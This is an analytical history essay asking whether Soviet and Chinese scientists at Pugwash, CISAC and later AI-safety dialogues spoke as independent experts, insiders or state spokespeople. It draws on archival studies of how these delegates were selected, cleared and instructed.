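# Independent Experts or State Spokespeople: Soviet and Chinese Participants in Scientist Dialogues, from Arms Control to AI Safety

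## Unofficial talks and the question of who speaks for whom

Since 1957, scientists from rival states have met outside official diplomacy to discuss dangerous technologies, at first nuclear weapons and more recently artificial intelligence. Western participants usually answered to a university, an academy or a think tank. Their Soviet and Chinese colleagues often had similar titles but depended on an authoritarian state for their posts and for permission to attend. Observers have never agreed on how to judge such meetings. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) mention critics who regarded the Western scientists campaigning for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Yet Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev both acknowledged the work of Pugwash, the best known of these forums, which shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

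In a hypothetical case, a weapons physicist from a closed state attends a conference "in a private capacity", meaning that his words do not commit his employer or government. In the morning he reads out a paper on missile defence that matches the official line, his government's public position, almost sentence for sentence. At dinner he tells an American participant that he thinks the official line is wrong and that several colleagues at home agree with him. The American then has to decide what to write in the trip report, because the physicist may have been giving his own view at dinner, or he may have been following instructions there too.

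Michael Wheeler's *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (2014), a study for an American defence research institute, lists the review and approval of prepared remarks among normal Chinese practices. Wheeler adds that interpreters, where organisers can afford them, work in the formal sessions but normally not at meals. Remarks at meals can be rehearsed too. In 1999 Hu Side, then head of the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons, hosted a dinner for visiting American weapons scientists and opened it with what Wheeler calls a "well-rehearsed speech" against a congressional report on Chinese espionage and the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade. In 2010 Hu put forward a proposal on missile defence at an unofficial meeting in Beijing, and the American ambassador Linton Brooks expanded on it the following year. Wheeler's account does not establish whether the proposal was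 Hu's own or the Chinese government's.

Most of the cases come from three forums. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash. The organisers invited scientists as individuals. Over the next two decades, governments on both sides came to value the meetings as a back channel.

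The US National Academies' Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) has held unofficial nuclear talks with Soviet and later Russian scientists since 1981, and with Chinese scientists since 1988. Its Chinese counterpart is the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control (CSGAC), which Hu Side chaired when Wheeler wrote.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023 to discuss the danger from advanced AI systems.

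### The tracks

Diplomats classify such meetings by who attends. Track 1 means talks between governments, including secret ones. Track 2 means unofficial talks among people who hold no government post, though retired officials often attend. In Track 1.5, serving officials or military officers join unofficial talks in a private capacity. Wheeler concedes that no firm rule separates Track 1.5 from Track 2. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) reviews the US-China nuclear talks as a Track 1.5 dialogue. They were first labelled Track 2, and the label changed as more officials came. Pacific Forum, the Honolulu institute that helped run them, described one round in Beijing as a gathering of some 80 experts, officials, military officers and observers, "all in their private capacity". Track 2 meetings on the same subject continue, and the American Academy of Arts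 and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) reports on recent ones between American and Chinese delegates.

The term Track 2 comes from *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981), an article partly about what Americans and Russians could usefully discuss. Joseph Montville was an American diplomat and William Davidson was the president of an institute for psychiatry and foreign affairs, and their definition reflects those backgrounds. They defined Track 2 as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" that is always open-minded and often altruistic, and they assumed that appeals to good will and reasonableness can ease a conflict. Montville later gave it a more practical purpose. In his 2006 essay *Track Two Diplomacy*, he describes a process that helps leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view, without formal bargaining, and insists that it is no substitute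 for official talks.

Wheeler treats the open-mindedness as an aspiration and observes that people come to these meetings with many motives. The 1981 definition also assumed that participants are free to be open-minded, which is disputed when they come from Moscow or Beijing.

The term "track one and a half" dates from 1994, when the Australian analyst Paul Dibb used it for a nominally unofficial workshop in Canberra attended by many soldiers and civil servants. The political scientist Herman Kraft (2000), in *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track Two Diplomacy in Southeast Asia*, notes that specialists generally regard the claim that officials attend such meetings in a private capacity as a "polite fiction". The fiction is still useful because it lets officials try out ideas that their governments can later disown.

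Many meetings also apply the Chatham House Rule, which the London institute Chatham House adopted in 1927, according to its *Our history*. Under the Rule, participants may use the information they receive but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. This protects speakers from being named in newspapers, but protects them less from members of their own delegation, who hear everything they say. A delegate who names a colleague in a report to the ministry breaks the Rule, but the foreign hosts are unlikely to find out.

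### Five questions in place of one

Whether someone was independent is several questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others. It helps to ask separately who selected them, who approved what they said, whether they believe it, whether they can reach leaders, and whether leaders listen.

Wheeler describes Major General Yao Yunzhu of China's Academy of Military Science, a regular at the unofficial nuclear talks, as both one of China's leading spokespersons on nuclear policy in the West and an especially knowledgeable participant. Her superiors chose her to appear at major conferences. In other cases it is less clear who chose the participant, because a state may have selected someone even when the invitation was addressed to that person individually. Pugwash's own committee drew up its guest lists, yet scientists from Communist states attended in official delegations. Kraft and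 colleagues cite a 1971 article in which Lawrence Scheinmann doubted for this reason whether Pugwash consistently counted as non-governmental.

Superiors can approve a text more easily than what a participant says in a discussion, because they can't clear answers to questions that nobody foresaw. In April 2013, a week after China published a defence white paper, Yao published a short essay answering Western criticism of it. Wheeler presumes that Yao's superiors approved or ordered the essay.

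Belief is the hardest of the five to observe. Yao reportedly sat on the working group that drafted the white paper. If so, her agreement with the official line is poor evidence that she was reciting it, because she helped write it. Experts in a closed state can sincerely defend abroad a policy they helped shape, but they can also defend one they unsuccessfully opposed.

Researchers at Yao's academy write reports for the military leadership and draft speeches for senior officers, and Yao has joined official delegations to the Pentagon. A university physicist may have no such access. Access does not guarantee influence, even in open states. The American organisers of the nuclear talks briefed several government staffs in Washington after the meetings, but American participants complained to Wheeler that even modest ideas rarely led to government action.

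Participants fall into three types, depending on the answers. An independent expert speaks from their own judgement and could contradict the government's position. A sanctioned spokesperson's role is to present positions the state has approved. An insider expert has their own views but depends on the state for their post, permission to attend and access to leaders.

| | Independent expert | Insider expert | Sanctioned spokesperson |
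|---|---|---|---|
| Who selected the person? | The organisers | The state, or the organisers with its permission | The state |
| Who approved the words? | Nobody | Officials, for prepared texts; less so for answers and asides | The state |
| Does the person believe them? | Yes | Often, not always | The role does not require it |
| Can the person reach leaders? | Sometimes in an open state, seldom in a closed one | Yes, through a post or a patron | Yes, mainly to receive instructions |
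| Do leaders listen? | It varies | Sometimes | Not for advice |

One person can play more than one of these roles over time. Hu Side behaved like a spokesperson at the 1999 dinner but may have been an insider expert in 2010. Western participants do not all belong in the left-hand column either. Kraft and colleagues ask what ties Western participants in Pugwash had to their own government agencies, and they cite the historian John Krige's claim that intelligence gathering played a part in scientific exchanges under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Open disagreement within a delegation occurs on both sides. Wheeler reports that it is not uncommon among Americans, even at talks meant simply to explain American nuclear policy, or among the Chinese participants at the nuclear talks in Beijing and Hawaii. But he thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell how far the Chinese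 participants' disagreements reflect the debate inside China.

### Shared beliefs across a border

If participants only recited official positions, ideas could cross between the sides only as reports of what the adversary had said. Political scientists describe an alternative with the concept of an epistemic community, a network of experts with a recognised claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy project. The definition comes from a 1992 special issue of *International Organization* introduced by Peter Haas. In the same issue, Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applies the concept to the Americans who developed the theory of nuclear arms control. Adler argues that their ideas spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the 1972 treaty limiting missile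 defences.

In Adler's account, the American community was a coalition of factions that shared some common ground but did not have to agree on everything. Its ideas prevailed because the American government first chose them as its basis for negotiating with Moscow, not simply because scientists found them convincing. The fifth question, whether leaders listen, is therefore part of Adler's theory.

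The theory depends just as much on belief. Members of an epistemic community test claims by the standards of their field. A Soviet physicist belonged to such a community if he accepted an American calculation because the physics was right, whatever his ministry had approved, but not if he accepted it because the ministry had told him to be agreeable. The Americans he met might not have been able to tell which was true. Scholars have reached mixed conclusions about how well actual forums fit the theory. Kraft and colleagues think that Pugwash resembled an international non-governmental organisation more than an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Simon (2001), in *Evaluating Track II Approaches to Security Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific*, studied the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a Track 2 body made up of national committees. Simon found some support for the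 theory in innovation, early warning and consensus building.

### The autonomy dilemma

Closeness to government gives unofficial participants privileged information and a position from which to influence policy, but it also weakens their capacity for criticism, which was the reason for having them. Herman Kraft called this recurring problem the autonomy dilemma.

His main case is ASEAN-ISIS, a network of Southeast Asian research institutes whose representatives have consulted the region's foreign ministers every year since 1993, which gives them more access than most scholars get. But some of the member institutes were government agencies and acted as such. In 1997, after Hun Sen's coup in Cambodia, several members drafted a critical statement. Others objected that it breached the principle of non-interference, and the network never issued it, though the draft did reach some foreign ministers.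 Insider experts accept roughly the same trade-off, giving up public criticism while keeping some ability to criticize in private.

CSCAP's founders had hoped that an unofficial forum would be a safe place to raise Taiwan with China, but China would join only if nobody ever discussed the subject there. The other committees accepted. In a postscript to the reprint of his article in CSCAP's *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region*, Kraft adds that in 2009 the Chinese representatives set terms for Taiwanese scholars who wished to attend the general conference, including a pre-approved list of names, so a government's representatives were vetting participants who were not their own. Kraft does not see the bargain with China as simply bad, because reports from CSCAP's study groups had by then gained a prominent place in the region's official security meetings.

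In a crude model, let *a* be a participant's access to leaders and *c* the participant's freedom to depart from the official line, each scored from 0 to 1. Let usefulness as a channel be the product, *ac*, so that a participant with no access or no freedom has no usefulness. If each gain in access brings an equal loss of freedom, then *c* = 1 − *a*, and usefulness is *a*(1 − *a*), which is zero at both ends and peaks at one quarter in the middle. The straight-line trade-off is an assumption. Kraft's cases support the idea that freedom falls as access rises, but they do not show at what rate.

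Participants from a closed state who are largely independent of their government have trouble serving as a channel to it. An exile can say anything, but no ministry at home is expecting a report. A scientist who stays and openly defies the official line risks losing the post and travel permit that made the conversation possible. Kraft saw a milder version of this problem in what he calls Track 3, the meetings of activist groups critical of their governments, whose participants could speak their minds but lacked an audience able and willing to act. Foreign listeners also gain less than they might hope. Wheeler warns that it takes time to find out whether a remark at an unofficial meeting signals a coming change in Chinese policy or is a personal view, and a personal view from someone without access may never influence policy. Technical facts are an exception because other scientists can check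 them, whoever supplies them. Pugwash, for example, was an early forum for sharing data on radioactive fallout.

A pure spokesperson fails in a different way, by adding little to what foreign governments can already read in white papers and hear from ambassadors. The spokesperson may also report the other side's arguments back home only as a note that it objected. When two spokespeople meet unofficially, they repeat what their embassies could have exchanged, and neither has the authority to agree to anything. Such meetings still have some value when official channels close. The exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended after the espionage report that Hu Side attacked over dinner, but experts from American universities and research centres kept meeting their Chinese counterparts.

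## How Soviet participants were chosen, cleared and instructed

In April 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote to the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, proposing a congress of Eastern and Western scientists on the deadlock in disarmament. He enclosed a draft of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, the statement that led to Pugwash. The Presidium of the Communist Party's Central Committee, then the country's highest political body, approved Skobeltsyn's reply, which was cautiously positive but asked for a meeting to edit the text. No such meeting took place before Russell published the Manifesto in July, and no Soviet scientist signed it.

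The historian Fabian Lüscher has traced how Soviet participants were chosen, cleared and instructed, using the records of the Soviet Pugwash Committee and scientists' personal papers. His *Party, Peers, Publicity* (2020) relies mostly on documents from 1955 to 1960, so applying its findings to the 1970s and 1980s is an inference. The evidence is uneven even for the early years.

| Step | Evidence |
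|---|---|
| Nomination | Documents for a London meeting in August 1955 |
| Party approval | Documents for 1955 and for the first Pugwash conference in 1957 |
| Exit permission | Documents for scientific travel in general; inference for checks on individual Pugwash delegates |
| Instructions | Documents for both conferences of 1958 and for the one at Baden in 1959 |
| Security-service presence | Historians name one man; his effect on his colleagues is inference |
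| Report on return | Documents for 1957, 1958 and 1960 |

### From invitation to return

Pugwash's organising body, the Continuing Committee, often invited people on the personal recommendation of someone already in the circle (Kraft and Sachse 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*). Soviet scientists needed official approval to accept. For the London meeting of August 1955, which discussed the Manifesto, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences and a deputy foreign minister put together a delegation, which the Presidium endorsed without objection. For the first Pugwash conference, the Presidium approved four people. Three were scientists from the Academy: Skobeltsyn, the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin and the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the delegation. The fourth was Vladimir Pavlichenko, officially Topchiev's translator and aide.

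Topchiev had joined the Party in 1932 and served as a deputy minister after the war. He then became the Academy's chief scientific secretary and a vice president, and he often linked its leaders with the Party's. In October 1956, two days after the Hungarian uprising began, he visited Russell in Wales, and Russell asked him about it. By his own account, Topchiev answered that he could hardly judge, because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other.

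Delegates also needed permission to leave the country, and the Party had long controlled all scientific travel. In *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain* (2024), da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov trace a 1945 invitation from the international chemists' union, which wanted a Soviet vice president. At least four lower levels of the bureaucracy endorsed the idea before the Central Committee approved the chemist Aleksandr Nesmeyanov. The official in charge of the chemical industry vouched that Nesmeyanov did not work on military chemistry or know its production secrets. After a spy scandal in 1947, the procedure became so slow that conference deadlines almost always passed before permission came. Travel became easier after Stalin's death in 1953.

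The test that Nesmeyanov passed would have excluded the people Western arms controllers most wanted to meet, because anyone who understood Soviet weapons knew secrets. Somebody in Moscow presumably weighed what each physicist knew against his usefulness abroad, but no document that Lüscher cites shows how.

Delegates then received written directives, as Soviet scientists going abroad normally did. In 1948, Soviet astronomers left for a congress with orders to resist any reactionary political use of the meeting and to press for Russian as an official language. The directives for the second Pugwash conference, held at Lac Beauport in Quebec in spring 1958, were twelve pages long. The delegation's main task was to mobilise scientists against nuclear weapons and tests. The delegates were to present "their" proposals in an opening statement and to use Sputnik, launched six months earlier, to show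 that mankind had to choose between coexistence and nuclear war.

Soviet delegates were instructed to treat weapons as the only source of radiation danger and peaceful nuclear installations as harmless. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste had exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, and the government was keeping the explosion secret. Mayak produced material for bombs, so the accident did not strictly contradict the instruction. But a delegate who knew about it could hardly have mentioned it in a discussion of nuclear safety.

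Later directives followed the diplomatic agenda of the time. Delegates to the third conference, held in Austria in September 1958, had to condemn American and British operations in the Middle East and promote Soviet scientific achievements. Those sent to Baden in 1959 had to insist on a complete end to nuclear tests and rebut Western objections about underground and high-altitude explosions. Under those orders, a geophysicist could discuss the detection of these explosions honestly but could not concede in open session that the American objections had merit.

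Lüscher treats these papers as Party directives, although they carry the name of the Academy's Presidium. Topchiev, a vice president of the Academy, may well have helped draft the instructions he then carried out.

Pavlichenko monitored the first conference for the KGB, the security service, while working as a translator. He also co-wrote several Soviet books about Pugwash, and by 1962 he belonged to the small Soviet committee that was discussing a joint study group with the Americans. His presence gave the other delegates a reason to be careful. Lüscher points out that little evidence survives about informal conversations at the meetings, so it is hard to establish whether they were more careful because of him.

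After each conference the delegation reported home. In August 1957 Topchiev told the Academy's Presidium of fierce political disagreements with the Americans, without going into detail, and added that scientists from different systems could still find a common language. He needed the disagreements to show that his delegation had conceded nothing, and the common language to justify another trip. The official statement from the 1960 conference in Moscow described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere", but in its internal report the Soviet delegation described American accusations from the very beginning and accused the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty of repeatedly provoking disputes.

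Lüscher borrows the historian Stephen Kotkin's phrase "speaking Bolshevik" for this use of approved language to demonstrate loyalty. Historians therefore have to read the delegates' reports with caution. A delegate who had departed from his instructions over dinner had good reason to leave that out, so the delegations were probably less obedient than the archive suggests.

The scientists also had to keep persuading the Party that the meetings were worthwhile. When Topchiev proposed the Moscow conference to the Central Committee in 1959, he called it "politically advantageous for us". *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 1972 his successor, Mikhail Millionshchikov, was still writing to the Academy's leadership to justify continued state support.

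### Four men and one question

A directive applied to the whole delegation, but its members did not all behave alike. By August 1962 the delegation had grown to 18 participants and four observers, including Pavlichenko. The American arms control analyst Donald Brennan spent much of that summer's conferences in Cambridge and London talking privately with members of the delegation. He wrote up these conversations for a small circle of readers in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (1963).

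Brennan considered General Nikolai Talensky, a regular at the meetings, a prominent military publicist but not necessarily an important planner. Over lunch, Talensky told him that a friend who commanded a division might fire his nuclear weapons without authorisation if the division was about to be destroyed in a conventional war. Brennan asked whether a combination lock on the weapon would help, if only a higher headquarters had the combination. Talensky answered that some clever fellow in the division would find a way round it.

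Brennan asked three more members of the delegation the same question. Vasilii Emelyanov, who had headed the Soviet atomic energy committee until the previous year, replied that it would still be possible to start a war. The physicist Igor Tamm, a Nobel laureate, gave an answer that Brennan remembered only as a call for general and complete disarmament, the official line. Lev Artsimovich, who ran Soviet research on nuclear fusion, studied the sketch for some seconds and suggested that the headquarters might be the White House or the Kremlin. He then observed that the lock would make the headquarters a much more attractive target. Brennan thought this an elementary point for a Western analyst, but Artsimovich was the first Soviet participant he had met who responded to the substance of such a problem.

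The comparison is a rough test of independence. Talensky knew no English and needed an interpreter. The locks were a technical idea on which the Soviet Union had no obvious position, so Artsimovich could think about them without contradicting anyone. Tamm was at least as eminent a physicist as Artsimovich but gave a stock answer, so scientific standing was evidently not enough to produce an open discussion. Talensky, who looks most like a sanctioned spokesperson, told a story about unauthorised nuclear use that is unlikely to have come from any directive. He may have planned other remarks, however. When he said that the Soviet Union already had plenty of mobile missiles, Brennan suspected that he meant the claim to reach Washington.

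Brennan was also unsure whom he was talking to. He had heard speculation that Artsimovich was the Soviet counterpart of Edward Teller, the American champion of the hydrogen bomb. In fact, Artsimovich had worked on separating isotopes for the atomic bomb, while Tamm had led one of the groups that designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, a younger physicist, had worked in Tamm's group.

The delegates did not always get their way at home. In 1961 the organisers began planning an international journal on arms control, and Topchiev, Talensky and Pavlichenko joined its editorial board. Brennan found them visibly keen to see it published. But in London they announced, with some reluctance, that a Russian edition could not circulate in the Soviet Union for the time being. Brennan guessed that officials in Moscow had noticed that Western editors might print papers on sensitive subjects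 that the Soviet editors could not veto.

### Institute directors and the committee of 1983

After Topchiev died in December 1962, the physicist and Party official Vladimir Kirillin led the Soviet Pugwash group until Millionshchikov took over in 1964. Millionshchikov was a physicist at the Kurchatov Institute, the centre of Soviet nuclear research, and a vice president of the Academy. From 1967 he also chaired the parliament of the Russian republic. Lüscher thinks the Soviet members increasingly set their own agendas while he led the group.

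Georgi Arbatov came to the dialogues as a Party intellectual. During the 1960s he had advised Yuri Andropov, later the Soviet leader, in the Central Committee's offices. In 1967 he became the first director of the Academy's institute for the study of the United States, and he later joined the Central Committee. A physicist who fell out of favour kept his scientific expertise, but Arbatov's value to both his own leaders and the Americans he met rested on his access, which makes him a clear case of an insider expert.

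Physicists and policy specialists worked together in the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace, Against the Nuclear Threat. A conference of scientists held in Moscow under the Academy's auspices founded the committee in May 1983, two months after President Reagan announced a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. Its chairman was Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy who had taken over the fusion programme after Artsimovich's death. His deputies included Roald Sagdeev, director of the Academy's Space Research Institute, and Andrei Kokoshin from Arbatov's institute. The physicists could calculate whether a space-based defence would work, and Kokoshin's colleagues studied American politics and strategy.

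The founders were senior people in the Academy, and the new body was independent of the government only in name. The Party leadership almost certainly approved it, judging by how such bodies were created. The committee became the main partner of American scientists who opposed Reagan's programme, and its members influenced Soviet policy as well as doing publicity work.

### The physicist who could not come

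Sakharov was well qualified to be a Pugwash delegate, but he never took part in a Soviet delegation. He had helped design the hydrogen bomb, was a full member of the Academy, and had argued against nuclear testing since the 1950s. But in 1968 he let an essay criticising both superpowers' systems appear abroad, and the authorities removed him from secret work. In 1975 the government refused to let him travel to Oslo to collect the Nobel Peace Prize, and in 1980 it banished him to the closed city of Gorky.

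Sakharov wrote to the Pugwash Conferences in 1975 and 1982. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, presents the letters as a rare criticism of Soviet science diplomacy from within. In the second letter, Sakharov complained that the Soviet delegates took part as "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine" rather than as independent scientists, which made the forum less useful for dealing with global security. He connected this with the growth of Soviet military power, the invasion of Afghanistan, the repression in Poland and the closed nature of Soviet society. In the two letters, he asked Pugwash to hold both superpowers to the same standards, defend human rights and protect persecuted scientists.

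The second letter was meant for the movement's anniversary meeting in Canada, but it reached the West only months later, so the people at the meeting could not answer it. The published abstract of *Two Letters* mentions no reply from Pugwash to either letter. The Academy could have stopped sending delegations if the conferences had taken up the case of a man whom the state had banished, which was an obvious argument for silence, whether or not anyone in Pugwash made it.

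Sakharov had never attended the meetings, and his description fits some delegates better than others. Artsimovich, who died in 1973, doesn't sound like a functionary in Brennan's notes. But Sakharov knew the institutions and many of the people. His absence also supports the view that a state has less need to control what delegates say if it decides who can travel, which is a stronger point than his complaint about discipline.

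An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 70 out of 100 qualified physicists support a government policy and 30 oppose it. Officials clear 90 per cent of the supporters for travel and 10 per cent of the opponents, which leaves 63 supporters and 3 opponents as possible delegates. Fewer than one in twenty of the delegates foreigners met would then oppose the policy, compared with nearly a third of the country's experts. This would happen even if every delegate spoke honestly.

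### The Senate staff's accusation and the replies

In May 1961 the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee released a 139-page staff analysis of Pugwash, part of an investigation led by Senator Thomas Dodd. The Federation of American Scientists reprinted the analysis's fifteen conclusions in a newsletter that year. Several relied on guilt by association. The staff objected to the Communist sympathies of some founders and to funding from Cyrus Eaton, the pro-Soviet industrialist who paid for the first meeting.

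The staff's more serious charge was that the Soviet delegates came as high-ranking, disciplined representatives, while the Americans came only as individual scientists. According to the staff, the Soviet government approved the conferences, and an Academy under Party discipline picked delegates with far more political, diplomatic and military experience than the Americans. The staff said these delegates appealed to the scientists' natural wish for cooperation and tried to make them feel bound by an international loyalty above their duty to their own government. They also pressed for unanimous statements and used the meetings to put pressure on American nuclear policy. The staff objected that Khrushchev received the proceedings while the American public did not, and that the American participants had no clear idea of how the Academy was related to the Party.

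The archives Lüscher used confirm much of this. The Party approved the delegations, and the delegates carried instructions to promote Soviet policy. But the staff had reached these conclusions on thin evidence. In *American Scientists in "Communist Conclaves"*, Rubinson (2020) writes that Dodd's only sources were favourable accounts of Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*.

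At Senate hearings on the test ban treaty in 1963, conservative senators also accused Soviet scientists of lying to Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, at the Moscow conference of 1960 while their government was planning nuclear tests. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's second staff analysis, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), again examined Soviet attempts to influence the conferences. The same year, a Pugwash working group in Czechoslovakia unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior Soviet specialist, told the American organisers that the conference had endorsed Soviet policies one-sidedly. Kraft and colleagues also cite later writers, including the historian Jeffrey Herf, as part of a body of critical work that sometimes presented scientists campaigning for arms control as direct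 threats to Western democracy.

Eugene Rabinowitch, the leading American organiser, answered doubts about the Soviet delegates' independence with his belief that science trains people in a detachment that protects them from partisan mistakes. This was a weak reply, because detachment is little use to a scientist whose superiors have written his opening statement. Topchiev gave a cleverer reply in September 1958, after he read out a greeting from Khrushchev and some Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviet delegates just repeated their government's position. He reported to the Academy that his delegation had persuaded them that the message instead showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government, but we have only his word that they were convinced.

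The organisers also took precautions. Kraft and Sachse report that senior British and American members tried to bring in Western scientists from across the political spectrum, including people with government ties. Rabinowitch and two colleagues publicly distanced themselves from Eaton in 1960. Eaton later complained that aggressive anti-communists, some linked to the CIA, were taking over the conferences.

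The claim that the Americans did not understand their Soviet colleagues was too sweeping. Brennan assumed that Talensky might be planting a story, noticed which delegates spoke for the record, and gave Artsimovich sketches that he expected him to take home. Not all the Americans may have been as alert as this sceptical analyst, but other men with government experience, including Henry Kissinger, attended the same conference.

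Pugwash statements resembled Soviet policy for more than one reason. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto called for an end to nuclear tests in 1955, before the Party had sent any delegation to Pugwash. When Soviet delegates were later instructed to push for a test ban, many Western participants already favoured one. Lüscher concludes that Soviet scientists had at least two loyalties, to the Party and to their foreign peers, which coexisted uneasily. Evangelista, whose earlier research challenged the idea that Soviet members merely promoted the Party's positions, adds that hawks in Moscow accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism.

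Western governments also tried to manage their scientists. In the early 1960s the State Department barred advisers to the American disarmament agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash, as Evangelista and colleagues note. In 1963 the British Foreign Office asked whether the Americans were planning to plant official views at that year's conference. Soviet controls were still far stricter. In a 1968 Pugwash report, Doty called on the United States to end the Vietnam War and on the Soviet Union to leave Czechoslovakia, and he continued to meet Soviet scientists for years afterwards. Sakharov lost his post that same year because of his essay.

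## How Chinese participants are chosen, cleared and instructed

Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist with a 1928 doctorate from the California Institute of Technology, represented China at the early Pugwash conferences. Before the first one in 1957, he was briefed extensively and met Premier Zhou Enlai. Unlike the Soviet delegation, which brought Pavlichenko, Zhou Peiyuan had no team of minders and translators, and he talked freely to the other guests. At the conferences he got to know the American physicist Leo Szilard and the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant, who was sympathetic to socialist causes. His conversations and what he had learned about the people he met then went into confidential reports for the Foreign Ministry. Wu (2023) recounts these details from the historian Gordon Barrett's research in a review of his book, *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*.

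A scientist who stayed at home could have much less say. In 1955 Russell wrote about his Manifesto to the geologist Li Siguang, the leading Chinese member of an international federation of scientific workers, as did the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Foreign Ministry officials met repeatedly to discuss China's position, consulted the premier's office and drafted replies in Li's name, but Russell never got an answer. Li, who was ill for much of that year, does not appear in the discussions.

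Barrett argues in the chapter *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (2022) that officials expected scientists to act as agents of the state abroad. But scientists who met foreigners had some choice over how they ran a conversation and how they reported it. No minder accompanied Zhou, so he may have been the only Chinese witness to his conversations with Oliphant, in which case the ministry had to rely on his account.

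Senior Party officials chose the participants, shaped their message and set their objectives. According to Barrett's article *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* (2018), the officials wanted to win over sympathetic foreign scientists and show solidarity with the Soviet Union. In 1960 they may also have hoped to open a back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration. A reviewer of *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* adds that participants' trips still included real science, such as lectures on their own research.

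Barrett also concludes that political suitability mattered far more than scientific knowledge in the choice of delegates, and he regards China's participation as a deception that hid its nuclear ambitions. John Krige, in the review forum by Evangelista and colleagues, objects that Barrett has no evidence that Western participants were fooled. He adds that other delegations served national strategies too, and points out that Jerome Wiesner did not need grooming because he could be counted on to present the views of official Washington. Wiesner resembled the Chinese delegates in presenting official views, but he was less tightly controlled, since he could have changed his mind during a conference and had no ministry waiting for his report.

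China soon stopped taking part in Pugwash. *Patronage Impossible* recounts that in September 1960 Cyrus Eaton told reporters the next conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department refused to admit Chinese physicists. Barrett's chapter treats the Moscow conference as the end of China's engagement under Mao, while Krige puts the end in 1964, when China tested its first nuclear weapon. Probably the scientists stopped attending after Moscow and the remaining contacts lapsed by 1964. Kraft and colleagues attribute the pattern of Chinese participation to China's worsening relations with the Soviet Union and its own weapons programme.

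During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, the Chinese Academy of Sciences closed and many elite scientists suffered political attacks and violence. Wu observes that the state had depended on these scientists' foreign friendships yet treated the scientists as dispensable. Some of the friendships survived. On a visit to China in 1974, Wiesner renewed his acquaintance with Zhou, whom he had met at Pugwash, according to *Controlled Exchanges*, Wang's (2019) history of American and Chinese scientists' talks on nuclear arms control.

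China returned to such meetings in the 1980s. According to the arms control specialist Li Bin, its weapons institutes began sending scientists to international dialogues at the end of the decade. In *Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue* (2011), Li credits Italian and American scientists with helping them. Members of the Italian Pugwash group ran a school on disarmament, ISODARCO, and took it to Beijing. The *List of Participants* for its first seminar there, undated but probably from the late 1980s, includes 45 people from Chinese institutions. They came from the weapons laboratories, the military academies, two ministries and the government's research institutes, and none came from a civilian university.

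### Clearance from the top, 1988

The best-documented case of Chinese clearance is the start of the talks between CISAC and its Chinese counterpart. Wolfgang Panofsky, the American physicist who chaired CISAC, had been advising China on a particle collider and used his visits to propose a dialogue. The Chinese Academy of Sciences replied at first that it was the wrong partner because it was a civilian institution. But in May 1988 it hosted a meeting for him with about thirty people. In his diary, Panofsky called the guest list "somewhat frightening" because it included people who worked directly on nuclear weapons. Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb, was among those who came.

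Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the weapons programme, was on the list but stayed away. Zhou Peiyuan, whom Panofsky had expected, also stayed away. Wang suggests a possible division of labour, with Zhou as the public face of China's interest in arms control and Zhu's associates as the insiders. At the day's end, the Academy's president could only call for more discussions of some kind, since the decision was not his to make. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate who knew both Panofsky and Zhu, then arranged a lunch for them. Zhu mentioned "political sensitivity" and promised to do his best.

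In October a CISAC delegation came to Beijing for two days of talks with six Chinese specialists. Zhu was again absent from the talks but sat next to Panofsky at the closing banquet, where he showed little interest in how they had gone. The reason emerged only after Zhu's death in 2011, when Hu Side, one of the six, recalled in a memorial article that the Chinese participants had reported to Zhu every night during the talks and that he had suggested questions to ask and opinions to express. Hu also recalled that Zhu had needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, before he could open the dialogue.

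Hu was writing to honour his former chief and had no reason to embarrass him, so he evidently thought the arrangement was normal. It was also looser than the twelve pages of directives that Soviet delegates took to Lac Beauport in 1958, because Zhu was a physicist responding each evening to what the Americans had said that day. But it makes the informal remarks harder to judge. On the last day, Chinese participants told the Americans in private that Beijing had softened its conditions for joining arms control talks. They may have been confiding in fellow scientists, or expressing an opinion that Zhu wanted them to express.

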